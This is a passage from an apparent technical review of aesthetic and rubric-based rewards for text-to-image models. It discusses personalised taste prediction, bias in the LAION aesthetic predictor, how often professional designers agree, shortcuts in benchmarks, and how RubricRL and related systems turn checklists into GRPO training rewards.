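| Optimized with HPSv3 | 959 |
| Optimized with Q-Align, another common score | 922 |

On the usual Elo scale, a 27-point lead means that people chose the image made for them over one made for someone else about 54 percent of the time. Nearly half of the improvement over the original image (22 of 49 points) also appeared when the image was made for another user, so a good part of PAMELA's contribution was a better estimate of shared taste.

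PAMELA can also target an age group, and its images for younger users had more saturated colours. This shows which colours the predictor rewards for that group. Maerten and colleagues take it as evidence that younger people prefer such colours, but they would need to ask younger and older viewers to confirm that. Higashi's summaries of art raters predicted whether the raters liked abstract works but didn't reveal their age or sex.

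A user can't read or correct the numbers that PAMELA learns about her. Several recent systems therefore describe a person's taste in words. *Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) has a model explain a user's past choices between images, infer the user's criteria, and judge new pairs by them. In *PREFINE* (2025), a language model plays the part of the user and writes three to five personal criteria for revising a draft story.

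Criteria can fit by chance when there are only a few examples. Suppose a user has picked one poster from each of five pairs, and only one poster in each pair has a certain feature that is unrelated to her taste. The chance that she picked the poster with that feature all five times is 1/32. If a language model considers 100 such features, about three will match her choices perfectly, and each will sound like a reasonable description of her taste.

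*Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (2026) checks each proposed criterion against the user's whole history and keeps it only if enough items meet it. If the threshold is 80 percent and the history has 20 items, at least 16 must meet the criterion. This removes criteria that fit only a few items. A criterion that nearly everything meets, such as "the text is legible", would still pass, so the method also requires criteria to distinguish this user's preferences from other outputs.

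*Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) describes a more restricted approach for app screens. A language model describes a user's taste using only four dimensions: the amount of imagery, readability versus visual polish, simplicity versus completeness, and light versus dark colours. For each one, it records which direction the user prefers and whether the dimension matters more or less to her, or marks it as unresolved. Accidental matches are much less likely with four dimensions than with 100 features. This format also allows for the reversals that Higashi found in art, because one user's guide can favour dark screens and another's light ones, but it can't represent preferences outside the four dimensions.

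### Whose taste a common score contains

In practice, a common score reflects the taste of the people who supplied the ratings, whereas the ceiling calculation assumed that it equals the average taste of the people who will see the images. The LAION aesthetic predictor is an important example because developers have used it both to select training images and to evaluate results. LAION, a non-profit, used it to pick images from a collection of more than five billion, and Stability AI trained the earliest versions of its image model Stable Diffusion on those images.

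Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, traced the ratings behind the predictor to three sets:

| Set | Images | Raters |
|---|---|---|
| AVA | 255,530, mainly photographs | Members of an English-language photography contest site, about 210 ratings per image |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | 146,372 AI-generated images | 294 AI enthusiasts, of whom the 50 most active gave 87.4 percent of the ratings |
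| LAION-Logos | 26,730 images from the web | 18 volunteers |

At least half of the images in the second and third sets have only one rating, so for those images the predictor learned one person's private taste and noise as if they were the image's quality. Schuhmann also chose the predictor's design by looking at its results, and decided how to combine the three sets by what he called his "subjective taste".

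Taylor and colleagues then scored about 330,000 artworks with the predictor. Developers often keep only images that score at least 6.5 out of 10. Of 214 works by Edouard Cortès, a painter of realistic city scenes, 208 reached that score, compared with one of 762 works by Picasso and none of 4,968 abstract paintings. The audit *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) quotes their conclusion that the predictor would be better described as "a measure of photorealism".

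No image from the Islamic, Egyptian, or Greek and Roman art departments of New York's Metropolitan Museum scored 6.5 or higher. These departments hold many three-dimensional objects, which the predictor also tends to score low, so we can't tell from this result whether it is biased against these cultures or against photographs of such objects. Images from the web were more likely to score at least 6.5 if their captions mentioned women, and less likely if their captions mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people.

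Taylor and colleagues trace these patterns to the western photographers and AI enthusiasts who supplied most of the ratings, and to Schuhmann's taste. Their explanation is plausible for realism, since about 60 percent of the training images came from a photography site. The influence of Schuhmann's taste is harder to establish. Retraining the predictor on other people's ratings would be a better test of both claims.

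A common score falls below the ceiling for an audience whose average taste differs from the raters'. If the score correlates at 0.8 with the audience's average and *s* is 0.25, its correlation with one person's taste is 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4, as long as the score's errors are unrelated to that person's private taste. It then orders about 63 percent of pairs correctly, compared with 67 percent at the ceiling. The LAION predictor would often do worse for viewers who prefer abstract art, because it tends to rank figurative pictures above abstract ones.

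The averages also hide how much the raters disagreed. The AVA dataset includes the full spread of votes for each photograph, and the AVA paper reports that people often disagreed most about unconventional ones. Schuhmann trained the predictor on the averages alone, so it learned nothing about this disagreement.

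## On which criteria do professional designers agree?

Hume expected people with practice and wide experience to judge art better than the public does. Professional designers have both, and they share terms such as hierarchy, contrast and spacing that could serve as rubric criteria. But if designers apply the same criterion to the same posters and reach different judgments, no judge model can agree with all of them.

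Professional designers often disagree about which design is better overall. In *DesignPref*, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2025) showed 20 designers the same 600 pairs of app screens and asked which screen in each pair was better. On average, two designers chose the same screen in 62.4 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.25. Agreement was highest for forms, at 72 percent, and lowest for screens such as camera controls, media players and logins, at 54 to 57 percent.

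It is unclear how expert these people were. Peng and colleagues describe them as professionals with at least a year's experience. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* reports identical figures, so it evidently uses the same data, but it says that some of them were students who had taken an introductory course.

Designers can also agree about particular qualities but disagree on an overall verdict. Two designers may both think that one poster has better lettering and the other better colours, and disagree only about which matters more. Asking about one criterion at a time removes that source of disagreement.

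### Nine criteria, one at a time

*TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) recruited ten graphic designers with four to ten years' experience through Contra, a network of independent creative professionals. Four image models each made a poster, logo, flyer or similar design for every prompt. One group of five designers saw prompts that described a style, and judged mainly aesthetic qualities. The other five saw prompts that described a layout, and judged mainly whether the designs followed it. Each criterion had its own set of 80 prompts. For each prompt, a designer compared the four designs in pairs to rank them from best to worst.

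To measure how similar two rankings are, Zhu and colleagues used Kendall's τ. Four designs form six pairs, so

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs ranked the same way} - \text{pairs ranked opposite ways}}{6}$$

Suppose one designer ranks the designs A, B, C, D and another ranks them B, A, D, C. They disagree on the order of two pairs (A and B, C and D) and agree on the other four, so τ is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and random rankings average 0. Since designers could not declare ties, the share of pairs that two designers order the same way is (1 + τ)/2.

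| Criterion | Group | Average τ | Pairs ordered alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested text rendered correctly | Layout | 0.224 | 61% |
| Spatial accuracy | Layout | 0.182 | 59% |
| Overall preference | Layout | 0.163 | 58% |
| Overall preference | Style | 0.159 | 58% |
| Mood and tone | Style | 0.147 | 57% |
| Colour accuracy | Layout | 0.144 | 57% |
| Visual hierarchy | Style | 0.128 | 56% |
| Typographic craft | Style | 0.119 | 56% |
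| Colour harmony | Style | 0.103 | 55% |

Every figure is higher than random ranking would plausibly produce, but none is high. For comparison, Zhu and colleagues calculated τ for groups of five people ranking four items in older datasets. It was 0.144 for types of sushi, 0.216 for films and 0.302 for images from four earlier image models.

Two designers would order only 61 percent of pairs alike on whether the requested text is correct, even though anyone can check spelling. The forced ranking probably explains much of this. If two posters both show "14 March" correctly, a designer still has to put one above the other, and the instructions also mentioned whether the typography suited the brief. A low τ on this criterion therefore doesn't mean that designers disagreed about the spelling. A yes-or-no question about spelling would have separated it from typography.

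Zhu and colleagues suggest that designers agree more where their profession has clearer rules, as it does for typography and layout. Their figures only partly fit this, because designers agreed less on typographic craft (spacing, alignment, and the choice and size of fonts) than on mood and tone, even though typographic craft has plenty of textbook rules. For both of the top two criteria, the prompt itself contains the answer. However, different people judged the two groups of criteria, on different prompts, so small differences between rows may not be due to the criteria.

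### Can judge models match the majority?

The same rankings can test a judge model, by comparing its choice in each pair with the choice most of the five designers made. Zhu and colleagues tested six vision-language models whose parameters anyone can download, and three scorers trained on ratings or votes. Averaged over the nine criteria, all nine scored between 0.499 and 0.543, where chance is 0.5. HPSv2.1 did best. The LAION predictor, which doesn't read the prompt, did worst, and scored only 0.411 on whether the requested text was correct.

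Zhu and colleagues showed the vision-language models each pair twice, swapping the positions of the images. The models chose the same position both times, and therefore a different image, in 44 to 87 percent of pairs, depending on the model. The scoring counted those pairs as half right, which pulled the totals towards 0.5 and hid some of the models' ability. In the remaining pairs, the models agreed with the majority 55 to 66 percent of the time, though these may have been the easier pairs.

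A small network trained on the designers' rankings did better, at 0.611. Zhu and colleagues compare this with 0.741 for a single designer and conclude that the network has a long way to go. But the 0.741 includes each designer's own vote in the majority she has to match. By that method, even designers who tossed coins would score 0.69. The published vote counts allow a fairer calculation, which compares each designer with the majority of the other four and counts a tie as half:

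| Vote of the five designers | Share of pairs | Score with own vote included | Score with own vote left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 17.3% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4–1 | 36.1% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3–2 | 46.6% | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Average | | 0.741 | 0.60 |

The difference comes from the close votes. When five designers split 3–2, a designer in the majority is compared with four others who are tied 2–2, and a designer in the minority is compared with four others who disagree with her 3–1. By this measure, the network predicts the group's vote about as well as another designer would.

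The network's score of 0.611 may also be partly due to luck, because it is the best result among several versions that Zhu and colleagues compared on the same validation pairs. The network scored 0.653 on pairs where the designers were unanimous and 0.602 on pairs where they split 3–2. If it had learned what designers agree on, that gap should have been much larger.

Newer closed models may be better judges than open ones. *AesCanvas* (Hu, Dong et al., 2026) asked models whether an image suited a particular purpose, audience or culture. One mistake it describes is approving a mourning dress as festive evening wear because its cut and material are attractive. Claude Opus 5 answered 91.7 percent of the 301 questions correctly. The best open-weight model reached 42.2 percent, and no model specialized in aesthetics reached 30 percent. But *AesCanvas* kept only questions with a single right answer,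 which a judge can often reach by knowing conventions. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model could rank four posters by colour harmony as designers would.

### Agreement at different stages of a project

Designers look for different things in a first sketch than in a file ready to print, so *The Human Creativity Benchmark* (Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues, 2026) divides creative work into three stages. In ideation, a model proposes directions; in mockup, it develops one into a definite design; and in refinement, it makes specific corrections. The study covered advertising images, brand images, product videos, landing pages (the first pages visitors to a website see) and desktop apps, with four models competing in each field.

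Twenty-eight professionals from 13 countries compared outputs in pairs, explained their choices, and rated each output from 1 to 5 for prompt adherence, usability and visual appeal. Hopkins and colleagues expected most agreement on prompt adherence and least on visual appeal. They report that agreement on prompt adherence was consistently higher, but their tables break agreement down by model and stage, so the size of the difference is hard to judge. By the refinement stage, ratings of usability and visual appeal correlated at 0.818, so a rubric that added the two would largely count the same thing twice.

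Hopkins and colleagues measured agreement within a whole group using Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1. If five people rank four designs identically, the designs' rank totals are 5, 10, 15 and 20, and W is 1. Totals of 8, 11, 14 and 17 give a W of 0.36, and equal totals give 0. Random rankings by five people give an average W of 0.2, so values near 0.3 indicate only slight agreement.

| Stage | W, advertising images | Usability gap, advertising images | W, landing pages | Usability gap, landing pages |
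|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideation | 0.345 | 0.10 | 0.484 | 1.03 |
| Mockup | 0.436 | 0.76 | 0.293 | 0.30 |
| Refinement | 0.549 | 0.70 | 0.333 | 0.20 |

In advertising, the usability gap, which is the difference between the best and worst models' average usability ratings, was small for first ideas, and people chose between them for varied reasons. By the refinement stage, they were looking for faults that would stop a client from using the image. Typography rose from 3 percent of the themes in their comments to about 34 percent, and some models handled typography much better than others.

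For landing pages, by contrast, agreement fell between ideation and refinement. In ideation, Claude Opus 4.6 won 80 percent of its comparisons and GPT-5.3 Codex won 25 percent, so most people favoured the same pages. By refinement, all four models produced working pages and won between 40 and 60 percent of their comparisons, and people increasingly explained their choices by personal preference.

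This suggests that, at any stage, professionals agree when some options have a fault they all recognize. Legibility, for example, helps them distinguish between designs only when some are illegible. The usability gaps fit this explanation but don't prove it, because averages also spread out when people happen to favour the same model. The comments are better evidence, although Hopkins and colleagues used them to explain the pattern after seeing it.

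They advise making models reliable where experts agree and steerable where experts disagree. A model that makes jazz posters, for example, should always get the date right but let the user choose between loud and muted colours. This is sensible, and it fits the earlier finding that lay viewers can want opposite things from art. But developers can't permanently sort criteria into these two groups, because as models stop making a certain mistake, experts' verdicts will depend more on their remaining disagreements.

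The figures for each stage come from about five people and six prompts in each of these two fields, so a few unusual prompts could change W considerably. The paper reports 5,940 pairwise choices, 5,940 ratings and 3,675 written comments, but the released files contain 3,174 choices, 2,116 rating records and 2,247 comments. If each record contains all three ratings, the files contain 6,348 ratings, twice the number of choices, as the study's design should produce. The paper may therefore count each choice twice, once for each model in the pair, but that wouldn't explain the missing comments.

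### Noise or a real difference in taste?

Hopkins and colleagues regard disagreement between professionals as a genuine difference in taste, while Zhu and colleagues regard it as noise around a weak order of preference that designers share. Both studies recruited designers through Contra, and Allison Nulty and Alexandria Minetti worked on both, so the opposite conclusions probably don't come from different kinds of designer.

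A developer's next step depends on whether designers disagree because their ratings are noisy or because their tastes differ. If the ratings are noisy, asking 50 designers instead of five gives a better estimate of their shared judgment. If tastes differ, asking 50 gives a precise average that may suit few of them, and a reward trained on that average pushes every poster towards it.

Zhu and colleagues base their conclusion partly on voting cycles, in which most designers prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. Random rankings would produce a cycle in 21 percent of prompts, but the designers produced one in 6 to 15 percent, depending on the criterion. Zhu and colleagues argue that groups with different tastes would have produced more cycles than chance, so they rule out such groups.

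That argument fails for the simplest kind of split, because two camps can disagree without producing many cycles. Suppose three of the five designers like minimal posters, two like busy ones, and everyone in a camp ranks the designs the same way. The three always form the majority, so the majority's preferences follow their ranking and never form a cycle. If the two camps' rankings are unrelated, the average τ is 0.4, and some carelessness would lower it to the levels in the study.

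In each group, one designer agreed least with the others on nearly every criterion. That designer may have had unusual taste or paid less attention.

A better test is to ask the same designers twice, the method that separated noise from private taste in lay viewers. If designers share one taste and differ only through noise, each should agree with her own earlier choices no more often than with a colleague's, which is 62.4 percent of the time for the app screens.

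The closest thing to such a test used the app screens. Thirteen of the 20 participants returned to 106 pairs on which the group had split 10–10 or 11–9. The participants kept 92.7 percent of their choices, according to *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*. Random choices would have matched about half the time. But the participants could see their earlier choices, and people tend to stand by a decision they have just been asked to explain.

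Their explanations do suggest real differences. Some wanted a calm screen with few options, while others found sparse screens underpowered. Some thought light colours more trustworthy, and others thought dark ones more premium. The researchers repeatedly split the prompts in half at random and checked whether each person gave similar reasons in both halves. The median correlation was 0.92 for whether people stressed readability or visual polish, 0.84 for whether they wanted simple or complete screens, 0.68 for imagery and 0.53 for light or dark colours. However, people may just be repeating favourite phrases, so these correlations don't guarantee that their choices were consistent.

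Predicting the choices themselves has proved harder. Peng and colleagues trained a separate model on each person's 360 choices, and it predicted that person's other choices with 60.2 percent accuracy. A model trained on everyone's choices, 20 times as many, reached 57.5 percent. They conclude that a small amount of data from one person predicts that person's choices better than a large amount of pooled data. A different method in the later paper reached 61.1 percent using only other people's choices, and adding eight of the person's own comparisons raised accuracy by only 0.93 percentage points. So far, the prediction method has affected accuracy at least as much as whose choices it uses.

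The disagreement probably comes from both noise and taste, which would explain both the stable reasons and the weak predictions. Peng and colleagues noticed that participants sometimes changed their minds while deciding, but didn't measure how consistent they were. Until someone does, a reward trained on designers' votes should at least take into account how the votes split. A pair that divides designers 3–2 should count less than one on which all five agree, whether the division comes from noise or taste.

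### Benchmarks that are too easy

One way to avoid the problem is to test judge models only on pairs that experts agree on. Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste*, planned to do this in TasteBench, a set of 250 pairs of visual designs, brand designs, book items and technical items. Three experts chose the better item in each pair, and all three agreed on 247 pairs.

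The benchmark contained two shortcuts. The better item was usually in the first position, so a program that always chose the first item scored 0.956. Words in the filenames also revealed the answer, and a program that read only those words scored 0.912. A judge model with the position bias that Zhu and colleagues measured could have appeared to match expert judgment on the original pairs if that bias favored the first image.

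Wu and colleagues shuffled the positions before testing five vision-language models. All five still answered every question about brands, books and technical items correctly, and they scored between 0.84 and 0.91 on the visual designs. The pairs were too easy because most contrasted a good item with an obviously bad one.

The planned filter would have dropped pairs with less than 60 percent agreement. It removed nothing, because when three people choose between two items, at least two must agree. A stricter filter would change what the benchmark measures. If Zhu and colleagues had kept only unanimous pairs, they would have lost more than 80 percent of the pairs, and the rest would probably include many designs with obvious faults. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that filtering by agreement may discard cases where tastes differ. A judge model could get a perfect score on a benchmark filtered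 this way and still be unable to choose between two competent posters.

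## How does a checklist become a training reward for images?

A judge model may be able to check whether a poster has the right date even if it can't choose between two competent posters. RubricRL, which Feng and colleagues released in November 2025, relies mainly on checks like this.

### From a prompt to a reward

Feng and colleagues used one OpenAI model, o4-mini, to write the criteria, select them and judge the images. For each prompt, the procedure has four steps:

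1. o4-mini proposes up to ten criteria, working from a list of eight aspects: visible text, the number of objects, their attributes, their actions, their positions, the coherence of the scene, aesthetic quality and style. The researchers repeat this several times with the aspects in a different order and pool the results.
2. o4-mini selects the ten most important criteria from the pool.
3. The image model produces 16 images.
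4. o4-mini checks each image against one criterion at a time. It returns 1 if the image fully meets the criterion and 0 if it clearly fails.

The reward is the share of criteria that the image meets:

$$R = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} y_i$$

Here *y<sub>i</sub>* is the answer for criterion *i*, so an image that meets seven of the ten criteria gets 0.7. The paper describes a weighting that adapts to the prompt, but this formula contains no weights, so an aspect counts for more only when several criteria concern it.

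The instructions for step 4 don't cover images that partly meet a criterion. This hardly matters for "exactly one white cat", but many images only partly meet "realistic lighting", and o4-mini has to judge each one a success or a failure.

With 16 images and ten criteria, each prompt requires 160 answers. One pass through the 11,000 training prompts takes about 1.76 million answers, which cost roughly $1,180. In a check of 1,000 pairs of prompts and criteria, o4-mini's answers matched human answers 94.8 percent of the time. That figure combines all kinds of criteria, so it doesn't show how well o4-mini judges the aesthetic ones.

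### From rewards to a change in the model

RubricRL then applies group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 to train language models in mathematics. GRPO doesn't need to know whether 0.7 is a good reward in itself, because it compares images made for the same prompt. Feng and colleagues keep four of the 16 images, taking some with the highest rewards and choosing the rest at random. Each of the four gets an advantage:

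$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{s}, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(R_j - \bar{R}\right)^2}$$

*R̄* is the average reward in the group, *s* is the standard deviation and *n* is the number of images. Suppose the rewards are 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5. The average is 0.7 and the squared differences from it add up to 0.08, so *s* is the square root of 0.08/3, or about 0.163. The advantages are therefore about 1.22, 0, 0 and −1.22.

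Training makes images with positive advantages more probable and images with negative advantages less probable. To keep a single group from changing the model too much, it maximizes the average of

$$\min\left(\rho_i A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_i\right)$$

where *ρ<sub>i</sub>* is the image's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that produced it. The clip function keeps *ρ<sub>i</sub>* between 1 − *ε* and 1 + *ε*. If *ε* is 0.2, making the first image more than 20 percent more probable brings no further gain.

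The two images with a reward of 0.7 each have an advantage of zero, so training treats them as equal, even though one may be dull and the other beautiful. They may also have failed different criteria, with an extra dog in one and a missing hat in the other.

A criterion affects the advantages only when some images in the group meet it and others don't. Suppose all four images meet the same seven criteria, and only one of them also meets a criterion about composition. The rewards are 0.8, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7, and the advantages are 1.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. The composition criterion alone determines the differences between the advantages, even though it supplies only a tenth of the reward. If it were so easy that all four images met it, it would not affect the advantages.

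### Results on following prompts

Feng and colleagues trained four image models with RubricRL and with several other rewards. They tested the trained models on GenEval, which checks whether images show the right objects in the right number, colour and position, and on DPG-Bench, which uses long, detailed prompts. The table compares RubricRL with the best of four rewards that give an image a single score (CLIPScore, HPSv2, Unified Reward and LLaVA-Reward-Phi). GenEval scores run from 0 to 1 and DPG-Bench scores from 0 to 100.

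| Image model | GenEval, before | GenEval, best single score | GenEval, RubricRL | DPG, before | DPG, best single score | DPG, RubricRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi3 | 0.762 | 0.809 | 0.847 | 81.3 | 84.9 | 86.1 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.524 | 0.573 | 0.601 | 78.0 | 80.2 | 81.4 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.841 | 0.852 | 0.909 | 82.4 | 86.0 | 86.2 |
| FLUX.1 Dev | 0.812 | 0.852 | 0.897 | 64.0 | 66.7 | 67.7 |

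RubricRL had the highest overall score in every case, though its lead on DPG-Bench was small. HPSv2 lowered Qwen-Image's GenEval score from 0.841 to 0.794.

The rubric had an advantage in these tests because the instructions for selecting criteria mention both benchmarks by name. They reserve six or seven of the ten places for what GenEval tests, such as objects, colours, counts and positions. The researchers also used GenEval scores to compare design choices. Ten criteria scored higher than four, eight or twelve, and yes-or-no answers scored higher than graded ones (0.847 versus 0.817). The best choices for aesthetic quality could be different. The researchers suggest that graded scores may suit subtler qualities such as colour, because they reward small improvements.

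A model's GenEval score is also a poor guide to how good its images look. In tests reported in *WeLM-Image*, the image model HiDream-O1-Image scored higher than Nano-Banana-Pro on GenEval (0.881 to 0.781) but lower for aesthetics on another benchmark, Qwen-Image-Bench (47.7 to 61.6 out of 100).

### What the criteria are about

The paper prints some of its rubrics in full. One is the worked example that o4-mini sees before writing its own, and two more are for a fashion photograph and a picture of two young owls. Together they contain 26 distinct criteria:

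| Prompt | Prompt faithfulness | Suitable background | Craft | Aesthetic merit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cat and a dog playing soccer | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A fashion photograph | 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Two young owls | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At least 22 of the 26 checklist items concern prompt faithfulness. For the owls, these items include the number of birds, the white speckles on their feathers and the colour of each beak. The list also includes the warm light and the curious expressions, but only because the prompt mentions them.

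The two criteria labelled "Aesthetic Quality" are both about craft. The one in the worked example requires sharp focus, realistic lighting and shadows, natural textures and no rendering artifacts. The one for the fashion photograph is nearly the same, so o4-mini may have copied the example. Both would be poor criteria for a screen print with flat colours, where realistic shadows could be a fault.

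Only one criterion clearly takes taste to apply. It requires the photograph's composition and lighting to convey a "balanced dialogue between nature and innovation". The phrase comes mostly from the prompt, and the rubric doesn't define what such a dialogue looks like, so that judgment is left to o4-mini.

Three rubrics are a small sample, but the instructions for selecting criteria also leave little room for aesthetics. After the criteria for prompt faithfulness, only three or four places remain for visual quality, and these must also cover realism and scene consistency. Few of RubricRL's criteria assess aesthetic merit, so its results are weak evidence about whether written criteria can capture it.

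### The aesthetic check

In an appendix, Feng and colleagues tested whether RubricRL also made images look better. They scored the images with the LAION aesthetic predictor, which was not used in training. Qwen-Image's average score rose from 5.33 to 5.68, and Phi3's from 4.96 to 5.36. RubricRL gave Phi3 the highest score of any reward they tested, but Qwen-Image scored higher with HPSv2, at 5.78.

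A different model did the scoring, so the improvement doesn't just come from training the generator to score well with o4-mini. The check also gives some assurance that better counting and colour matching didn't make the images look worse. But whether people would find the new images more beautiful depends on how well the predictor's scores match their taste. Taylor and colleagues found that the predictor strongly favours realistic pictures, and RubricRL also rewards realism, so the higher scores may mean only that the images became more photographic.

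Part of RubricRL's aesthetic gain may come from prompt faithfulness. CLIPScore measures how well an image matches its prompt and has no criteria for beauty, yet training on it raised Phi3's aesthetic score from 4.96 to 5.16, about half of RubricRL's gain. This is possibly because a weak model's mistakes, such as tangled bicycles, also look bad. Training the stronger model, Qwen-Image, on CLIPScore brought no improvement.

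Feng and colleagues also asked people to pick the best image for each of 100 prompts, and the participants chose RubricRL's most often. However, they were told to consider how well the images followed the prompt and the rubric, as well as how they looked. A more direct test of aesthetic quality would be to show people pairs of images that meet the same criteria and ask only which looks better.

Another experiment suggests that training for faithfulness may not improve appearance. In *Arena-T2I Hard*, Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026) used a checklist that sorts questions into faithfulness and aesthetics, and rewarded only the answers about faithfulness. The checklist also links related questions. If the image has no dog, for example, a question about the dog's sweater counts as failed, so a sweater on a cat can't earn the point.

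Training the image model SD3.5 Medium on this checklist raised its faithfulness score by 8 percent but didn't raise its PickScore or HPSv3 score. Training on HPSv3 alone raised that score by 33 percent and cut faithfulness by about 14 percent. With FLUX.1 Dev, training on the checklist alone lowered PickScore by 2.5 percent, while rewarding both at once raised faithfulness by 10.5 percent and PickScore by 3.5 percent. For PickScore and HPSv3, only the direction of these changes is informative. These results conflict with RubricRL's appendix, perhaps because RubricRL included some criteria about craft and style, or the two studies measured appearance with different models.

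### A separate reward for appearance

For *WeLM-Image*, released in November 2026, Tencent trained four judge models to assess prompt faithfulness, aesthetics, rendered text and naturalness. Only the faithfulness reward follows RubricRL. A model writes the criteria from the prompt alone, and the judge then sees all the images for that prompt together, which makes small differences easier to detect.

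Tencent built the aesthetic reward in three stages:

1. The developers trained a model to compare two images for the same prompt by composition, lighting, colour harmony, texture and overall appeal. Its training data included the preferred image, the visible evidence for that choice, scores for each dimension and the importance of each dimension.
2. They had this model compare each image with several others for the same prompt, and combined the results into one target score per image.
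3. They trained a second model to predict the target from a single image, so that scoring during training requires no comparisons.

They also trained a detector for deformed bodies and objects as part of this reward.

The dimensions resemble a rubric, but the developers don't define good composition or colour harmony in words. The model learns these qualities from examples. When describing the reward, the developers don't say whether people or another model made the comparisons. The target scores also depend on which images are compared, so an ordinary image can score well against weak ones.

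*Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar division. Its faithfulness reward does not count aesthetic merit, so an image that lacks a requested object scores low however attractive it is. For the aesthetic reward, people rated images from 1 to 5 on quality (including lighting, colour balance and texture) and on freedom from structural errors and artifacts, and a model learned to predict the ratings. The reward is the average of the five possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives to each. For example, probabilities of 0.3 for a score of 3, 0.5 for 4 and 0.2 for 5 give a reward of 3.9. Such fine-grained rewards rarely tie, whereas a rubric with ten yes-or-no criteria allows only eleven different rewards.

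The researchers took the prompts for these rated images from a collection of high-quality portraits, but they also use the resulting reward for other subjects. The features that make portraits appealing may not suit a landscape or a poster. For pictures of people, they add a third reward for facial attractiveness and realistic skin and hair. This makes the sitter's looks part of the standard for a good portrait, which a painter such as Rembrandt would not have accepted.

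Xu and colleagues also trained a reward on choices between pairs, and concluded that ratings lead to better images because they record how good an image is, not just which of two is better. Tencent started from comparisons rather than ratings. The evidence for ratings is limited, because Xu and colleagues support their conclusion with sample images and their two datasets differed in more than format. People choosing between pairs had to consider prompt faithfulness first, then structural errors, then texture, and finally aesthetic appeal. A fairer comparison would have people rate and compare the same images under the same instructions.

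After training with all three rewards, the model's rating in an arena where users vote between anonymous images rose from 1115 to 1193. On Qwen-Image-Bench, its aesthetics score rose by 1.6 points and its creative generation score by 6.7. The aesthetic reward's share of these gains is unknown because they come from the whole training procedure.

### Putting the two rewards together

The developer still has to combine the rewards. Adding the raw scores can let one of them dominate, because they use different scales. Xu and colleagues therefore calculate an advantage for each reward separately and then take a weighted average:

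$$A_i = \sum_{k} w_k\,\frac{R_{k,i} - \bar{R}_k}{s_k}$$

Here *k* stands for a particular reward and *w<sub>k</sub>* for its weight. Tencent also normalizes each reward separately. Suppose the four images from the earlier example also get aesthetic scores from 1 to 5:

| Image | Rubric reward | Aesthetic score | Advantage, rubric alone | Advantage, raw scores added | Advantage, normalized separately with equal weights |
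|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 3 | 1.22 | 0.24 | 0.61 |
| B | 0.7 | 4 | 0 | 1.20 | 0.61 |
| C | 0.7 | 2 | 0 | −1.20 | −0.61 |
| D | 0.5 | 3 | −1.22 | −0.24 | −0.61 |

The aesthetic score now separates images B and C, which had the same rubric score. But if the raw scores are simply added together, the aesthetic score almost determines the outcome, and training hardly discourages image D even though it fails half of the criteria. Normalizing the two rewards separately gives them the same influence.

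This also magnifies trivial differences. Aesthetic scores of 3.01, 3.02, 3.00 and 3.01 would produce exactly the same last column, although such small gaps are probably noise. Tencent's developers reduce this problem by dropping prompts for which the combined reward varies too little between images. A prompt can still pass this filter if its rubric reward varies a lot while its aesthetic scores barely differ.

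The weights still have to be chosen. *WeLM-Image* sets them by type of prompt, giving more weight to text for typography and to aesthetics and deformities for portraits. *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes changing the weights during training to avoid over-optimizing any one dimension. *SenseNova-U1.5* alternates between prompts for aesthetics and prompts for rendered text during training, each with its own reward, so it doesn't have to weigh the two kinds of score within one image.

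A rubric can also discourage invention when the prompt leaves room for it. Ban and colleagues, who worked with votes from Arena, give the example of a country road in an Impressionist style. A painter might add flowers or a woman walking, but a criterion against unrequested objects would penalize both. The researchers therefore had a language model sort the prompts into strict, neutral and open, and applied such criteria only to the strict ones. On 400 prompts labelled by two of the researchers, the model agreed with them about which were strict 89.5 percent of the time. For the other prompts, the score learned from votes counts more in judging whether the additions improve the picture.

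### Aesthetics inside the rubric

Some developers include aesthetics in the rubric. *Unified Thinker* (2026) describes a judge model that scores each image 0, 1 or 2 on each of three criteria, which are prompt match, realism and aesthetic quality, and then averages the scores. Aesthetic quality makes up a third of the reward, but the rubric defines it only as overall visual appeal, so this criterion is in effect a coarse scalar reward.

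Presentation slides allow more exact criteria. *Building Presentation Intelligence for High-Quality Slide Generation* (2026) breaks aesthetic quality into five measurements: the slide's proportions, empty space, overlap between elements, visual balance and text readability. A program calculates each one from the finished slide and the reward is their average, so it doesn't depend on a judge model's taste. But most of these measurements detect faults, so two slides with clear text and no overlaps could get the same reward even if a designer would use only one of them.

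## Can criteria be learned from people's choices, and do they predict them?

In RubricRL, a language model writes the criteria based on the prompt, and nobody checks them against people's choices. A developer who has preference pairs can instead start from those choices, look for written criteria that would explain them, and test the criteria on new pairs.

### From explanations to weights

AutoRubric-T2I, which Kao and colleagues released in May 2026, starts from 256 preference pairs and produces one rubric for all prompts:

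1. Google's Gemini-3-Flash sees both images and the one people preferred, and explains the preference.
2. Gemini turns the explanations into general criteria and merges duplicates.
3. A judge model, such as the open model Qwen3-VL-8B, checks each image against each criterion. The score is the probability the judge gives to answering "yes".
4. A regression gives each criterion a weight and drops those that don't help to predict the choices.
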